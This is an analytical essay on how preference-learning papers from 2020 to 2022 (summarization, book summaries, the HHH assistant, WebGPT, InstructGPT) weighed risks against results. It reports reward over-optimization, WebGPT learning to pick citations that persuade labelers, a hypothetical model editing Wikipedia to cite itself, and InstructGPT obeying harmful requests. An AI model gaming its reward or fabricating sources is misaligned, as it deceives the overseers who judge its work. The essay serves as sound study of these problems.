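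The paper next described the benefits of learning from human preferences. It said that many applications optimize a simple measure that only roughly matches what the designer wants, and gave the example of YouTube recommendations that promote click-bait. Learning from preferences directly, it suggested, might bring such systems closer to human well-being. The paper's own experiments similarly found that ROUGE, a crude measure, made a poor target. But the paper didn't test recommendations, and the example supports the method less than it appears to, because a click is also a choice between options. Unlike people clicking on videos, the paper's labelers had training, time and instructions to judge quality, so the benefit depends on collecting that kind of judgment rather than on using preferences as such.

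"Learning to summarize from human feedback" said that in the long term, as systems become more capable, their mistakes will be harder to spot and have worse consequences. A wrong summary does little damage, and anyone can detect it by reading the original article. By contrast, the paper suggested that a car trained to imitate human drivers might be much less safe than one trained on human preferences. It described its techniques as "promising steps" towards reducing such risks.

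The general worry would fit almost any paper on AI safety, and the paper includes no experiment with driving. Its most relevant result, which the statement leaves out, is that over-optimization can produce a system that scores well on its reward model but poorly with the people whose judgments the reward model stands for. With summaries, the failure was obvious because the text was absurd. People might not notice it in a task where mistakes are hard to see, which is the situation the authors were worried about. They did say in their section on future directions that it is particularly hard to tell whether a system is aligned when people can't easily evaluate its output.

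"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" said that its techniques "enable malicious actors to more easily train models that cause societal harm". Someone could use human feedback to make a model more persuasive and manipulate people's beliefs, to make people dependent on the technology, or to produce large amounts of abuse aimed at particular individuals. The paper said there were "few obvious solutions" to these problems.

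This follows from how the method works, since a reward model can learn whatever its labelers reward. No experiment in the paper measured persuasion or dependence. Cost may offer little protection, because the 2019 team had changed a model's style with only 5,000 comparisons, so a cruder project could cost far less than this one. The 2020 team also released its comparisons and code for running its smaller models, and did not discuss in the impact statement whether this could help anyone with bad intentions.

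"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" attributed all three harms to people who intend them. At least one, dependence, could also arise without malice, if a company trained a chatbot on its users' approval to make a product people like.

**Who defines good behavior.** Models trained this way could affect many groups, so it matters whose idea of good behavior the labelers reinforce. The authors thought this posed little difficulty for summaries, but that researchers' own labels should probably not be the "gold standard" for tasks on which people disagree more deeply. They wrote that developers should involve people from the affected groups in defining good behavior, and hire them as labelers.

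This part of the statement is the most closely connected to what the team did. The researchers had defined a good summary themselves and kept labelers who agreed with them, which is the arrangement they advised against for harder tasks. They also published a voluntary survey of 21 labelers, of whom 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and none were 60 or older.

The summarization paper's data suggest that even summaries were not straightforward to judge. Researchers disagreed in more than a quarter of the comparisons. In one example from the appendix, a woman without a mother in her life dreads crying in front of her future mother-in-law while shopping for a wedding dress. Four labelers chose a summary that caught the general situation but got a detail wrong, and three chose one that was accurate but missed the point. Which summary is better depends on how much accuracy matters compared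 with coverage, and a reward model's scores have to favor one or the other.

**Bias from Reddit.** "Learning to summarize from human feedback" used Reddit posts because they are harder to summarize than news. The posts often contain offensive material or reflect social biases, so the models can produce biased or offensive summaries. The paper recommends a thorough study of potential harms before using the models in a product. Its warning is more specific than a general one about biased data because it names the dataset and explains why it was chosen. The team's precautions included removing posts about graphic sex or suicide and summaries with a lot of profanity. The team did not report measuring how often the trained models wrote something biased.

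"Learning to summarize from human feedback" ends its impact statement with automation and the risk that, without suitable policies, the resulting unemployment could seriously harm society. The authors were unusually plain in accepting some responsibility, writing that "we are increasing the likelihood of many jobs being automated". But their argument would fit almost any successful machine learning paper, and they didn't connect it to their own finding that labelers preferred the models' summaries to those written by people, although those people were Reddit users adding a line to a post rather than professional editors.

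### Capability as a finding and as a harm

The paper's main result is a capability gain. According to the abstract, its models outperform both human-written summaries and much larger models, and the list of contributions starts with the same finding. A model that outperforms one ten times its size is also much cheaper to run for a given quality, which matters to anyone deciding whether to build a product with the method.

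The impact statement contains none of these figures. It refers to capability in its opening, as the generality of the technique, and in its last paragraph, as a cause of unemployment. The authors do not discuss whether a method for getting better work out of a small model could lead companies to release such models sooner or invest more in them. They also do not mention rivalry between AI developers.

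In the 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues gave safety and better language models as their two reasons for doing the research. In the 2020 statement, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their "primary" motivation was the benefit of aligning systems with the designer's preferences. That benefit includes greater usefulness, since an aligned summarizer is a better summarizer, but they no longer listed usefulness as a separate aim. They wrote explicitly about machines becoming able to do more only when describing a risk.

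### How much the rule explains

The 2019 paper had no impact statement, and the only harmful output it described came from a bug. A year later, most of the same people described misuse, bias and mass unemployment. The NeurIPS rule is the obvious explanation, and several details support it. The reviewer's comment shows that the section was already in the version submitted to the conference. In the published paper, the section starts at the top of page ten, after the nine pages of content that NeurIPS allowed for accepted papers. It covers what the conference asked for, first benefits and then harms. Malicious use and job loss appear nowhere else in the paper.

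The NeurIPS requirement for an impact statement doesn't explain the length of the one in "Learning to summarize from human feedback." A few sentences would have been enough. The paper might even have omitted the discussion, since NeurIPS excused work too general to have a particular application in view, and the impact statement begins by calling the techniques generic.

Stronger models may also explain why the 2020 paper discussed these risks. Its largest model had almost nine times as many parameters as the 2019 model, whose best summaries were mostly copied sentences. A warning that human feedback could produce a persuasive, manipulative writer would have sounded far-fetched in 2019. It was easier to take seriously once the models wrote their own summaries and labelers preferred them to human-written ones. The same is true of the paragraph on jobs.

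Some of the harms don't depend on this, though. The 2019 team had also trained on Reddit posts, so its models could pick up the same biases. It had also learned how much depends on what labelers reward, and its sign error had shown that a small change could make the method produce offensive text. The team could have discussed all of this in 2019, but it wrote about it as an engineering problem or not at all. The new requirement therefore explains why these points appeared in 2020 better than the new models do, although the researchers may also have thought harder about labelers after the trouble they had with them.

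The NeurIPS requirement probably influenced the safety argument least. Stiennon and colleagues also made that argument in their introduction, citing "longer-term concerns" about misalignment as part of their motivation, and the 2019 paper had given a similar reason without being required to. The requirement most likely prompted the list of harms. After NeurIPS stopped requiring a separate statement, OpenAI still included an impact section in its book-summarization paper of September 2021, and Anthropic included one in its first assistant paper that December.

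## 2021: book summaries, a general assistant and a model that searches the web

Between September and December 2021, OpenAI published two more papers on preference learning and Anthropic published its first. All three teams wrote about the effects of their work, but some based their warnings more closely on their own results than others did.

### Summarizing a book in pieces

A labeler can read a Reddit post in about a minute, but Wu and colleagues found that reading a book took over 12 hours and summarizing it took another hour. They calculated that the labeling time behind their main results, enough for about 100,000 short tasks, would have covered at most 2,000 whole books. They treated book summarization as one case of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that are too long or too specialized for people to judge easily. Their other example was summarizing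 an entire field of research.

Their method splits the book until each piece is short enough for a person to judge. A program first cuts the book into passages of roughly 600 tokens (words or parts of words), about 200 for an average book. A version of GPT-3 summarizes each passage, using its summaries of the preceding passages as background. The program then joins these summaries into new texts, 10 to 13 at a time, the model summarizes each text, and the process repeats until a single summary is left. Labelers train the model on these small tasks by writing some summaries and comparing others. A person can trace an odd claim in the final summary back through the earlier summaries to the original passage.

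Labelers can miss mistakes because they check each summary only against the text it was written from. Above the lowest level, that text consists of other summaries, so the next labeler takes any mistakes in them as given. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that short passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal.

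People still had to read the books to judge the final summaries. Two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human-written summaries sometimes got these scores too, which is the basis for the abstract's claim that the model matched human quality for about 5% of books. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones. They often read like lists of events, and the model frequently confused characters. In a summary of the novel *In an Instant* that scored 2, the narrator's best friend dies in a crash that the friend survives and investigates in the book.

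The whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues expected this, since errors add up, but it matters for the safety argument because people who supervised only the individual steps would have overestimated the quality of the whole-book summaries.

The project also partly answered a question the 2020 experiments had left open, which was whether labelers' time is better spent comparing summaries or writing them. Wu and colleagues had the same labelers do both for the short passages at the bottom level. With a 6-billion-parameter model, 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 written summaries. With twice as much data, the mixture was clearly better, and each comparison took less than a third of the time needed to write a summary. This is a capability effect, because a developer gets a better model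 for the same labeling budget.

### An impact statement that refers back to 2020

The broader-impact section in Wu and colleagues' paper is about half as long as the one in the 2020 paper. They wrote that the impacts were similar to those described in the 2019 and 2020 papers, and referred readers to the 2020 paper for more discussion. The 2019 paper has no broader-impact section, so in practice the reference is only to the 2020 paper.

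"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" repeated two of the 2020 harms, misuse and job loss, in one sentence and in milder words. Instead of "many jobs", it said that better alignment "could also lead to increased automation of some jobs". It also repeated the question of whose idea of good behavior a model should follow. It left out manipulation, dependence and targeted abuse, which the 2020 statement had named as kinds of misuse, so readers would have to look them up there.

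Decomposition, or splitting tasks up, lets developers use human feedback to train models on harder tasks. The authors added that this "amplifies both the potential benefits and the risks". That is a fair description of the method, because if people can supervise work they could not otherwise judge, they can also train a model to do that work, whatever its purpose. But the authors wrote nothing more on the subject and gave no example of a risk that would grow.

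"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" says that its models still make many mistakes and should not be deployed where accuracy matters. It also says that a faithful summary could pass on harmful or biased content from the book. The paper mentions SparkNotes as a place to find existing summaries, but it does not discuss what automatic summaries might mean for authors, publishers or companies that sell study guides. Nor does it discuss competition between AI developers.

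### Why study alignment on a general assistant

Askell and colleagues wanted to study alignment in a chat assistant that tries to help with any task in text, a much broader system than a summarizer. They defined an aligned assistant as "helpful, honest, and harmless" and explained what they meant by each word.

A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, asks for details it needs, and ideally redirects requests that rest on a misunderstanding, such as a request to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant is accurate and well calibrated, so it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It should also be honest about its own abilities, which takes more than imitating the tone of a humble expert. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with advice that could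 have serious consequences.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. These criteria can conflict, since an assistant can't help someone build a bomb without harming others. The paper acknowledged that all three are partly subjective and left whoever deploys a system responsible for how alignment is defined. Its appendix listed questions that the definition leaves open, including whether an AI system should align with its users, its developers or humanity, and how it should combine the wishes of people who disagree.

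They chose such a broad system mainly because it had become possible. If researchers can work on a problem directly, they wrote, "one needs a good excuse for not doing so", and until recently the excuse had been that no capable general-purpose AI existed to study. A general assistant also receives all kinds of requests, so it can reveal many failures that a specialized system would not, and it lets researchers compare alignment techniques on equal terms. The authors thought that making current models helpful, honest and harmless would reduce the damage those models do to society and provide a baseline for work on more advanced ones.

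They thought even repeated failure to align current models would have some value, as a persuasive argument for spending more on alignment and for "more cautious norms around scaling up and deploying models". They did not discuss whether developers would be willing to slow down in response to such failures, which the argument depends on.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" gave only research reasons for building an assistant that helps with any text task, though a company could also sell one.

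### What alignment cost at different model sizes

Askell and colleagues made language models act as assistants by writing a prompt, a text placed before the user's message. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. A language model tends to continue a text in the same manner, so it answers the user as that assistant would. The team tried this on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, but did not yet train an assistant with reinforcement learning.

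"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" measured the alignment tax by giving models programming problems with and without the prompt. The smaller models did significantly worse with it, apparently because it confused them, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt made models slightly worse at every size. The paper concluded that the tax was small for large models and titled the section "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses".

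The bonus is weaker evidence than it looks. When the team added the prompt, it also turned each programming problem into a conversation in which the assistant falsely claims to have tested the function and to know that it is correct. Because a language model continues text to match what came before, that claim might improve its code even without the 14 example conversations. The prompt is also a mild intervention, and the team warned that stronger ones might reduce performance more, as Ouyang and colleagues found a few months later with RLHF.

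Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt reduced toxicity, and when the test began with a toxic sentence, the reduction was greater for larger models. The team's main test of alignment consisted of about 200 pairs of answers that the authors had written, and they said that they had not tried to separate alignment from capability. Larger models scored better on this test even without the prompt, so some of the measured improvement in alignment came from greater capability.

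### "Without regard for safety"

Much of the rest of the paper compares training methods. Models trained on preferences did much better than models trained to imitate good answers on tasks where answers range from worse to better, such as summarizing, and they often improved more as they got larger. Training on preferences brought little benefit when an answer is simply right or wrong, such as whether code passes its tests. Askell and colleagues also reduced the number of human judgments needed by first training the preference model on millions of ready-made pairs from the web, such as more and less popular answers on the question site Stack Exchange, or Wikipedia pages before and after someone removed vandalism.

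Askell and colleagues wrote in their broader-impact section that results such as their comparisons "may also be useful for improving AI capabilities, without regard for safety". The earlier OpenAI papers had presented wider usefulness as a benefit, or had named particular harms that might follow from it, such as unemployment. Askell and colleagues were the first in this line of work to list as a concern that alignment research could advance AI capabilities. This concern also matches their results more closely than most of the 2020 statement matched the experiments on summaries.

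They replied that understanding how and why machine learning systems work will be essential to making them safer, and that comparisons like these contribute to that understanding. This is a good reason to do the research, but less clearly a reason to publish all of it. They did not estimate how much publishing it all would speed up other developers, or say how they weighed that against the benefit.

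They gave more space to misuse, which they introduced with the proverb that the road to hell is paved with good intentions. They worried most that alignment techniques work equally well for any set of values. An efficient technique could produce capable systems for misinformation, censorship or oppression, and people could twist a word like "harmless" into something Orwellian. Censorship and oppression suggest misuse by governments, whereas the 2020 statement described manipulation and harassment by unnamed "malicious actors".

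Askell and colleagues also worried that progress on alignment might serve as "an excuse for carelessness", or persuade people that the problem was solved. They answered that organizations deploying AI systems must take responsibility for their systems' behavior. They granted that research "may help to make such deployments possible", but thought what mattered was whether deployed systems were safe and beneficial in practice.

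This comes close to a point about incentives, because a company in a hurry to release a product has the most use for such an excuse. But the authors did not mention rivalry between AI developers, and they discussed incentives only for the contractors who rated the models. The contractors barely distinguished the 13-billion-parameter model from the one four times its size, which the authors attributed partly to the contractors' incentive to finish quickly.

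### A model that looks things up

About two weeks later, OpenAI published WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues built a text-only web browser that GPT-3 could operate by writing commands. The model reads a question and a description of the current page, then writes a command to search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, scroll, or quote a passage. When it has collected enough quotations, it uses them to write an answer with references.

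GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so contractors first demonstrated them by answering about 6,000 questions with the browser, and the model learned to imitate them. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five". The contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers to provide training data for a reward model. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10, so collecting the data took roughly 5,000 hours.

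The best model researched and wrote 64 separate answers to each question, then returned the one the reward model scored highest. It did not use reinforcement learning, and it needed more computing for each answer. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the model trained only by imitation 68% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained by reinforcement learning.

Judges also preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, with ties counting as half, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. The authors put more trust in the first comparison because, in the second, judges had no references to check and some of the Reddit answers had taken little effort.

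On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. With a prompt that encouraged caution, GPT-3 had answered about half the questions with "I have no comment". WebGPT nearly always attempted an answer, and sometimes quoted an unreliable source. When asked whether a wish will come true if you dream of it, it answered that the power of thought can make this happen.

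### More accurate and easier to believe

In their discussion, Nakano and colleagues noted that the harm from false statements depends on how often the model makes them and how much people rely on them. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its answers looked more authoritative, partly because of the citations. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, a well-documented problem called automation bias. Greater accuracy could therefore lead to more misplaced trust, especially on unfamiliar kinds of question, where the model could make more mistakes than a person.

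Unlike the misuse in the 2020 statement, this risk doesn't require anyone to mean harm. A company could train its model to be accurate, add references for good reasons, and still mislead its users more effectively. The team did not test how much people trusted the answers, so this was only a prediction. They suggested documenting the model's limits and doing more research.

According to the WebGPT paper, the model inherits GPT-3's biases, which influence what it searches for and what it leaves out. It could also entrench existing beliefs, because it assembles answers from existing sources. And it usually accepts the assumptions built into a question, which could strengthen what the user already thinks. OpenAI put this last point more strongly in its announcement of WebGPT, writing that the model "tends to reinforce the existing beliefs of users".

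The team's own experiment only partly supports that. The researchers wrote 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, wording each topic in a skeptical, a neutral and a believing way. For example, they asked both when the moon landing happened and why the government faked it. Believing questions tended to get less accurate answers, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The models, especially the larger ones, rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on this.

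A second small test gave a clearer result. The team collected 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty included the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on any other named culture. The test covered only one question, but people who ask it are unlikely to notice that the answer assumes a particular country. The team suggested improving the model and its training, and perhaps limiting who could use it.

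### Who decides what counts as accurate

References were meant to make the contractors' labeling work manageable, because checking whether a quotation supports a claim is much easier than checking whether the claim is true, which can take expert knowledge. Nakano and colleagues therefore told them to judge whether each claim was common knowledge or supported by a reliable source, and not to investigate the facts themselves.

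Nakano and colleagues recognized that this rewards a model for choosing references that convince labelers, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. This kind of over-optimization is harder to see than the absurd summaries of 2020. A labeler who reads only the quotations can't tell a one-sided answer with respectable sources from a good one, because they don't know what the model left out. The paper described WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions of questions as an early sign of this problem, and predicted that more capable models would make it worse. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that citing sources would eventually "not be enough". The paper and the announcement both proposed debate as a remedy, so that models would have to look for evidence on each side.

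Someone also has to decide which sources a model that searches the web should treat as reliable. The WebGPT paper called this a problem "with societal implications" and said that the researchers had made difficult judgment calls that they did not expect everyone to agree with. They thought the model was still too crude to have learned much of the detail in these judgments, but they expected such decisions to matter more as AI systems improved. They asked for help from other disciplines.

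According to the WebGPT paper's appendix, 56 contractors supplied the data, and five of them provided about half of it. Two labelers agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. If a system like this became widely used, a handful of contractors would have had a large influence on what it treated as a well-supported answer. The paper's discussion does not mention these figures.

### The web form and the burden of proof

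The last risk concerns training as well as use. WebGPT browsed the live web, and Nakano and colleagues wrote that if it could also fill in forms, it could edit a Wikipedia article and then cite that article as a reference. The model could learn to do this even if no human demonstrator had done it. If it happened to make such an edit during reinforcement learning and labelers liked the resulting answer, training would make it more likely to do so again.

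The WebGPT paper considered the risk of its model exploiting web access very low. The browser allowed only Bing searches and links that already existed, and the model was far from capable of getting around these limits. The paper cited a science fiction novel to illustrate how a more capable system might do so. It proposed that the "burden of proof of safety" for giving a model web access, even during training, should increase with the model's capability. It also suggested tripwire tests, which could help catch a model early if it starts to exploit its access.

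Most advice in earlier impact statements was about deployment, such as studying harms before putting a model into a product. This rule also applies in the laboratory, before anyone outside has used the model. It doesn't specify a level of capability, who has to be convinced, or what evidence is required, so a developer would have to work out nearly everything that makes it binding. OpenAI added in its announcement that it was working on internal safeguards, but didn't describe them.

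### "One of the main ways people learn about the world"

In the first paragraph of the introduction, Nakano and colleagues wrote that systems for answering open-ended questions could become "one of the main ways people learn about the world". That prediction gives the section on risks more weight. A habit of assuming that weddings are American is a minor flaw in a prototype, but it would matter a good deal more in a system that much of the public relies on. They connected some of their concerns to wider use, as when they wrote about entrenching beliefs and norms, but they didn't return to the prediction or ask what it would mean if it came true.

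The WebGPT paper does not discuss the ways people already learn about the world. Bing appears only as a tool that the model uses. People who read a finished answer may never visit the pages behind it, which would affect publishers that depend on visitors, but the paper mentions following up on sources only as a benefit to users. The researchers blocked Reddit and Quora so that the model could not copy answers from them, but they did not discuss what might happen to such question-and-answer sites if people took their questions to a machine instead. They credited the idea of using references to a 2021 paper called "Rethinking search", so they were at least familiar with the possibility of changing how search works.

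They did not write about rival developers either, although Facebook researchers had published a chatbot in July 2021 that wrote its own search queries and used the results in its replies. Askell and colleagues cited that work, but Nakano and colleagues left it out of their survey of related research.

The omission became relevant later, when readers argued about WebGPT under *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a post by Jacob Hilton, one of the project's leaders. One critic accepted that connecting GPT-3 to the web was not dangerous in itself, but expected the main effect of the research to be that more people would train models this way. Another reader replied that Facebook had done this first. The comparison isn't exact, because Facebook's model received a set of documents for its query, while WebGPT could keep searching and click on links. Either way, the burden-of-proof rule doesn't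 address the critic's objection, because a developer can apply the rule to its own models and still help developers who don't apply it by publishing the method.

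## 2022: InstructGPT and the case that alignment pays

In January 2022, about six weeks after publishing the WebGPT prototype, OpenAI made models trained on human feedback the default in its only commercial product, an API that lets customers send text to a language model and get text back. The API's previous default was GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word on web pages, and that is not the same as doing what a customer asks. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022). When a user asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it may write more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. That would be a sensible continuation on a web page that lists writing exercises.

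The new models were called InstructGPT. In their March 2022 paper on the models, Ouyang and colleagues made a more explicit economic case for alignment research than appeared in any earlier preference-learning paper.

### Training on customers' requests

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It tested candidates on how well they spotted sensitive text, how often their rankings of answers matched the researchers', and how carefully they answered delicate requests.

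InstructGPT's training had three steps. Labelers wrote answers to some of about 13,000 training prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Labelers then ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning on 31,000 customer prompts trained the fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

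Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, where a notice told them that the company might train on what they typed. Labelers had to write prompts to train the first of these models, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement. Only about 18% asked for classification or for answers to questions, the tasks that academic datasets mostly cover. Customers thus largely chose the tasks, as researchers had in the earlier projects.

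Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests, "since this is what we really care about". They explained that training a model to refuse harmful requests would require difficult design decisions, which they left for later work.

### What the labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 does better when the prompt begins with a few examples of a model following a user's instructions, so two of the authors competed to write the best opening of this kind. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the winning opening.

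The test somewhat favored InstructGPT, because customers had written its prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT. The team repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. The team also hired a second group of labelers who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. This makes it unlikely that the model had just learned the tastes of 40 people, although the second group came from the same two companies as the first.

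The customers' prompts seem to have mattered a good deal. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The researchers concluded that the public datasets don't reflect how people use language models. This finding also has commercial value, because a company can collect prompts from its customers, which a university lab usually can't do.

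InstructGPT also made things up less often. In tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the text supplied, it added other information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The paper's introduction says that on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The results section describes the improvement as "small but significant" and notes that the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which labelers preferred to the full GPT-3, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

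InstructGPT still made odd mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that experts had several theories. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The paper suggests that labelers may have taught it to hedge, because their instructions told them to reward humility about what one knows.

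### Following bad instructions as well as good ones

The toxicity of the models' output depended on the instruction. Ouyang and colleagues gave models the openings of sentences, many of them offensive, and used an automatic tool to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. Without any instruction, the largest InstructGPT model and GPT-3 both averaged 0.23. With an instruction to be polite and respectful, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.20 while GPT-3's stayed the same. With an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language", InstructGPT's score rose to 0.40 and GPT-3's to 0.29. The team summarized the respectful case as about 25% fewer toxic outputs.

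InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on social bias. One test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two versions of a sentence, such as one that calls a mechanic "he" and one that calls the mechanic "she". An unbiased model would assign them equal probability. InstructGPT's probabilities differed about as much as GPT-3's, and they differed more when it was instructed to be respectful. The paper does not settle how to interpret this increase, because the instruction seemed to make the model favor one version more strongly whether or not that version fitted a stereotype.

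An example in the appendix shows the problem with obedience more vividly. The researchers asked both models how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 listed other questions, including how to get an ex-girlfriend back. InstructGPT gave a paragraph of advice on choosing a quiet part of the store and hiding the goods. The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the problem, but the toxicity scores show the same pattern over thousands of sentences.

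GPT-3's failure to follow instructions had accidentally given some protection against misuse, and InstructGPT removed part of that protection. The InstructGPT paper called the tendency to follow harmful instructions "perhaps the greatest limitation" of its models. The 2020 paper on summarization had warned that human feedback could help malicious users but had not measured this effect. The InstructGPT paper reported experimental evidence of it, from a model that customers could already use.

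### Sixty against 3,640

OpenAI could improve its product by training a bigger model or by training an existing one further with human feedback. Labelers preferred the small InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many parameters. By this rough measure, human feedback had helped users more than a hundredfold increase in size.

Alignment also took little compute compared with training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations per second for a day. Applying RLHF to it took 60, or 1.6% as much, and training it on demonstrations alone took 4.9. They inferred that spending more on aligning existing models was, for the moment, a better investment than training larger ones.

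They limited this conclusion to the present ("right now") and to the tasks their customers brought. The evidence limits it further. The hundredfold figure compares 1.3 billion parameters with 175 billion, and nobody had trained a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 to test whether customers would prefer it. Labelers' preferences also measure only part of what a model can do. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the small InstructGPT model scored 55% and GPT-3 scored 78%. The small model could give helpful replies to ordinary requests, but it had not acquired the abilities of a model a hundred times larger.

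The paper's reporting of costs is also incomplete. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that data collection and experimental runs together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had, but they didn't give the fraction. In the checklist that NeurIPS required with the conference version, they answered "no" to whether they reported total compute, and "no" again for labelers' hourly wages and total pay. That is a large gap for a method that relies mainly on human work, though the total would have to be very high to overturn the comparison with GPT-3's cost.

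More basically, human feedback and model size are not really alternatives, because RLHF needs a pretrained model to work on. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, Ryan Lowe and Leike explained that the process "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out. They added that it used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining, so it had a limited ability to teach the model anything new. On this account, a larger model has more to unlock, and a developer that wants the best product will use both. OpenAI applied the method to its own largest model. The finding gives developers a strong reason to invest in human feedback but little reason to stop scaling up.

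### What alignment cost, and what the fix recovered

The first models trained with RLHF paid an alignment tax, getting worse at several academic tests. The remedy that Ouyang and colleagues found was to keep showing the model ordinary text while it practiced on customers' prompts. In the notation used earlier for the reward and the drift penalty, the model then maximizes

average of [r − β log(π/π₀)] over its own answers + γ × average of log π over pretraining text.

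The first part rewards answers that labelers would like. The second, weighted by γ, which the team set to 27.8, rewards the model for still predicting web pages and books well. A heavier drift penalty would have been simpler, but it didn't work. Even with β at a hundred times its usual value, the losses on the two tests they tried remained, and the reward fell considerably.

The table gives scores for models that saw no worked examples in the prompt. All the tests use a scale from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

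| Test | GPT-3, 175B | RLHF only, 175B | RLHF and pretraining text, 175B | RLHF and pretraining text, 1.3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 55.2 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 45.5 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or comparing) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 25.8 |

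Mixing in pretraining text more than repaired the loss on HellaSwag and recovered most of the losses on SQuAD and translation. RLHF had halved the score on DROP, and the fix recovered only about two of the fourteen points lost. With worked examples in the prompt, SQuAD returned to GPT-3's level and DROP came within two points of it. The paper acknowledged that the model still lagged on DROP, SQuAD and translation, and warned that pretraining text could bring back unwanted behavior. Mixing it in at the chosen rate also doubled the training time, which is already included in the 60 petaflop/s-days.

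Customers might not have cared much about these losses, since few of them were asking for anything like DROP. The paper's concern was that a tax "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable on these tasks". Its discussion section extended the point to the future. Developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and that incentive might leave highly capable systems unaligned. The paper described its own results as "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique".

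### Incentives without rivals

This argument resembles one about competition between developers, but it doesn't depend on competition. OpenAI offered both models, and its customers could still choose GPT-3 after InstructGPT became the default. If InstructGPT translated badly, a customer who needed translations had a reason to use the less aligned model. Even a developer with no rivals might skip an expensive safety step to save money.

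Rivalry would make the problem much worse, because a developer that accepted the alignment tax could lose customers to one that didn't. It would also limit what a single company could do, since OpenAI can accept a worse score on DROP but can't make that choice for anyone else. Ouyang and colleagues made neither point. They named Anthropic only in a footnote, as the new employer of one of the authors, and the only competition they described was the contest to write a prompt for GPT-3. Their argument seems to imply competition between developers that they did not acknowledge. The 2018 DeepMind paper on reward modeling had at least mentioned competition briefly.

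The InstructGPT paper's remedy was also purely technical. If people will avoid a safety method that makes models less capable, one can either reduce that loss of capability or require everybody to use the method. The paper discussed only the first option in connection with the alignment tax.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also does not consider what happens if the alignment tax is negative, as its results for customers suggest. A safety method that also makes a better product has the advantage of needing no regulation or persuasion to spread. But companies will then adopt it for the product's sake, including companies with no interest in the safety problems that motivated it, and they may apply it only as far as it is profitable. Obedience to users made InstructGPT a better product, but its developers still had to work out how to make it refuse harmful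 requests.

### Misuse, high stakes and control of the model

Ouyang and colleagues opened their broader-impacts section by saying that they wanted language models to do more good, which they hoped to achieve by training models to do "what a given set of humans want them to do". This careful wording refers to a particular group rather than humanity in general, and it leaves open whether that group wants anything good.

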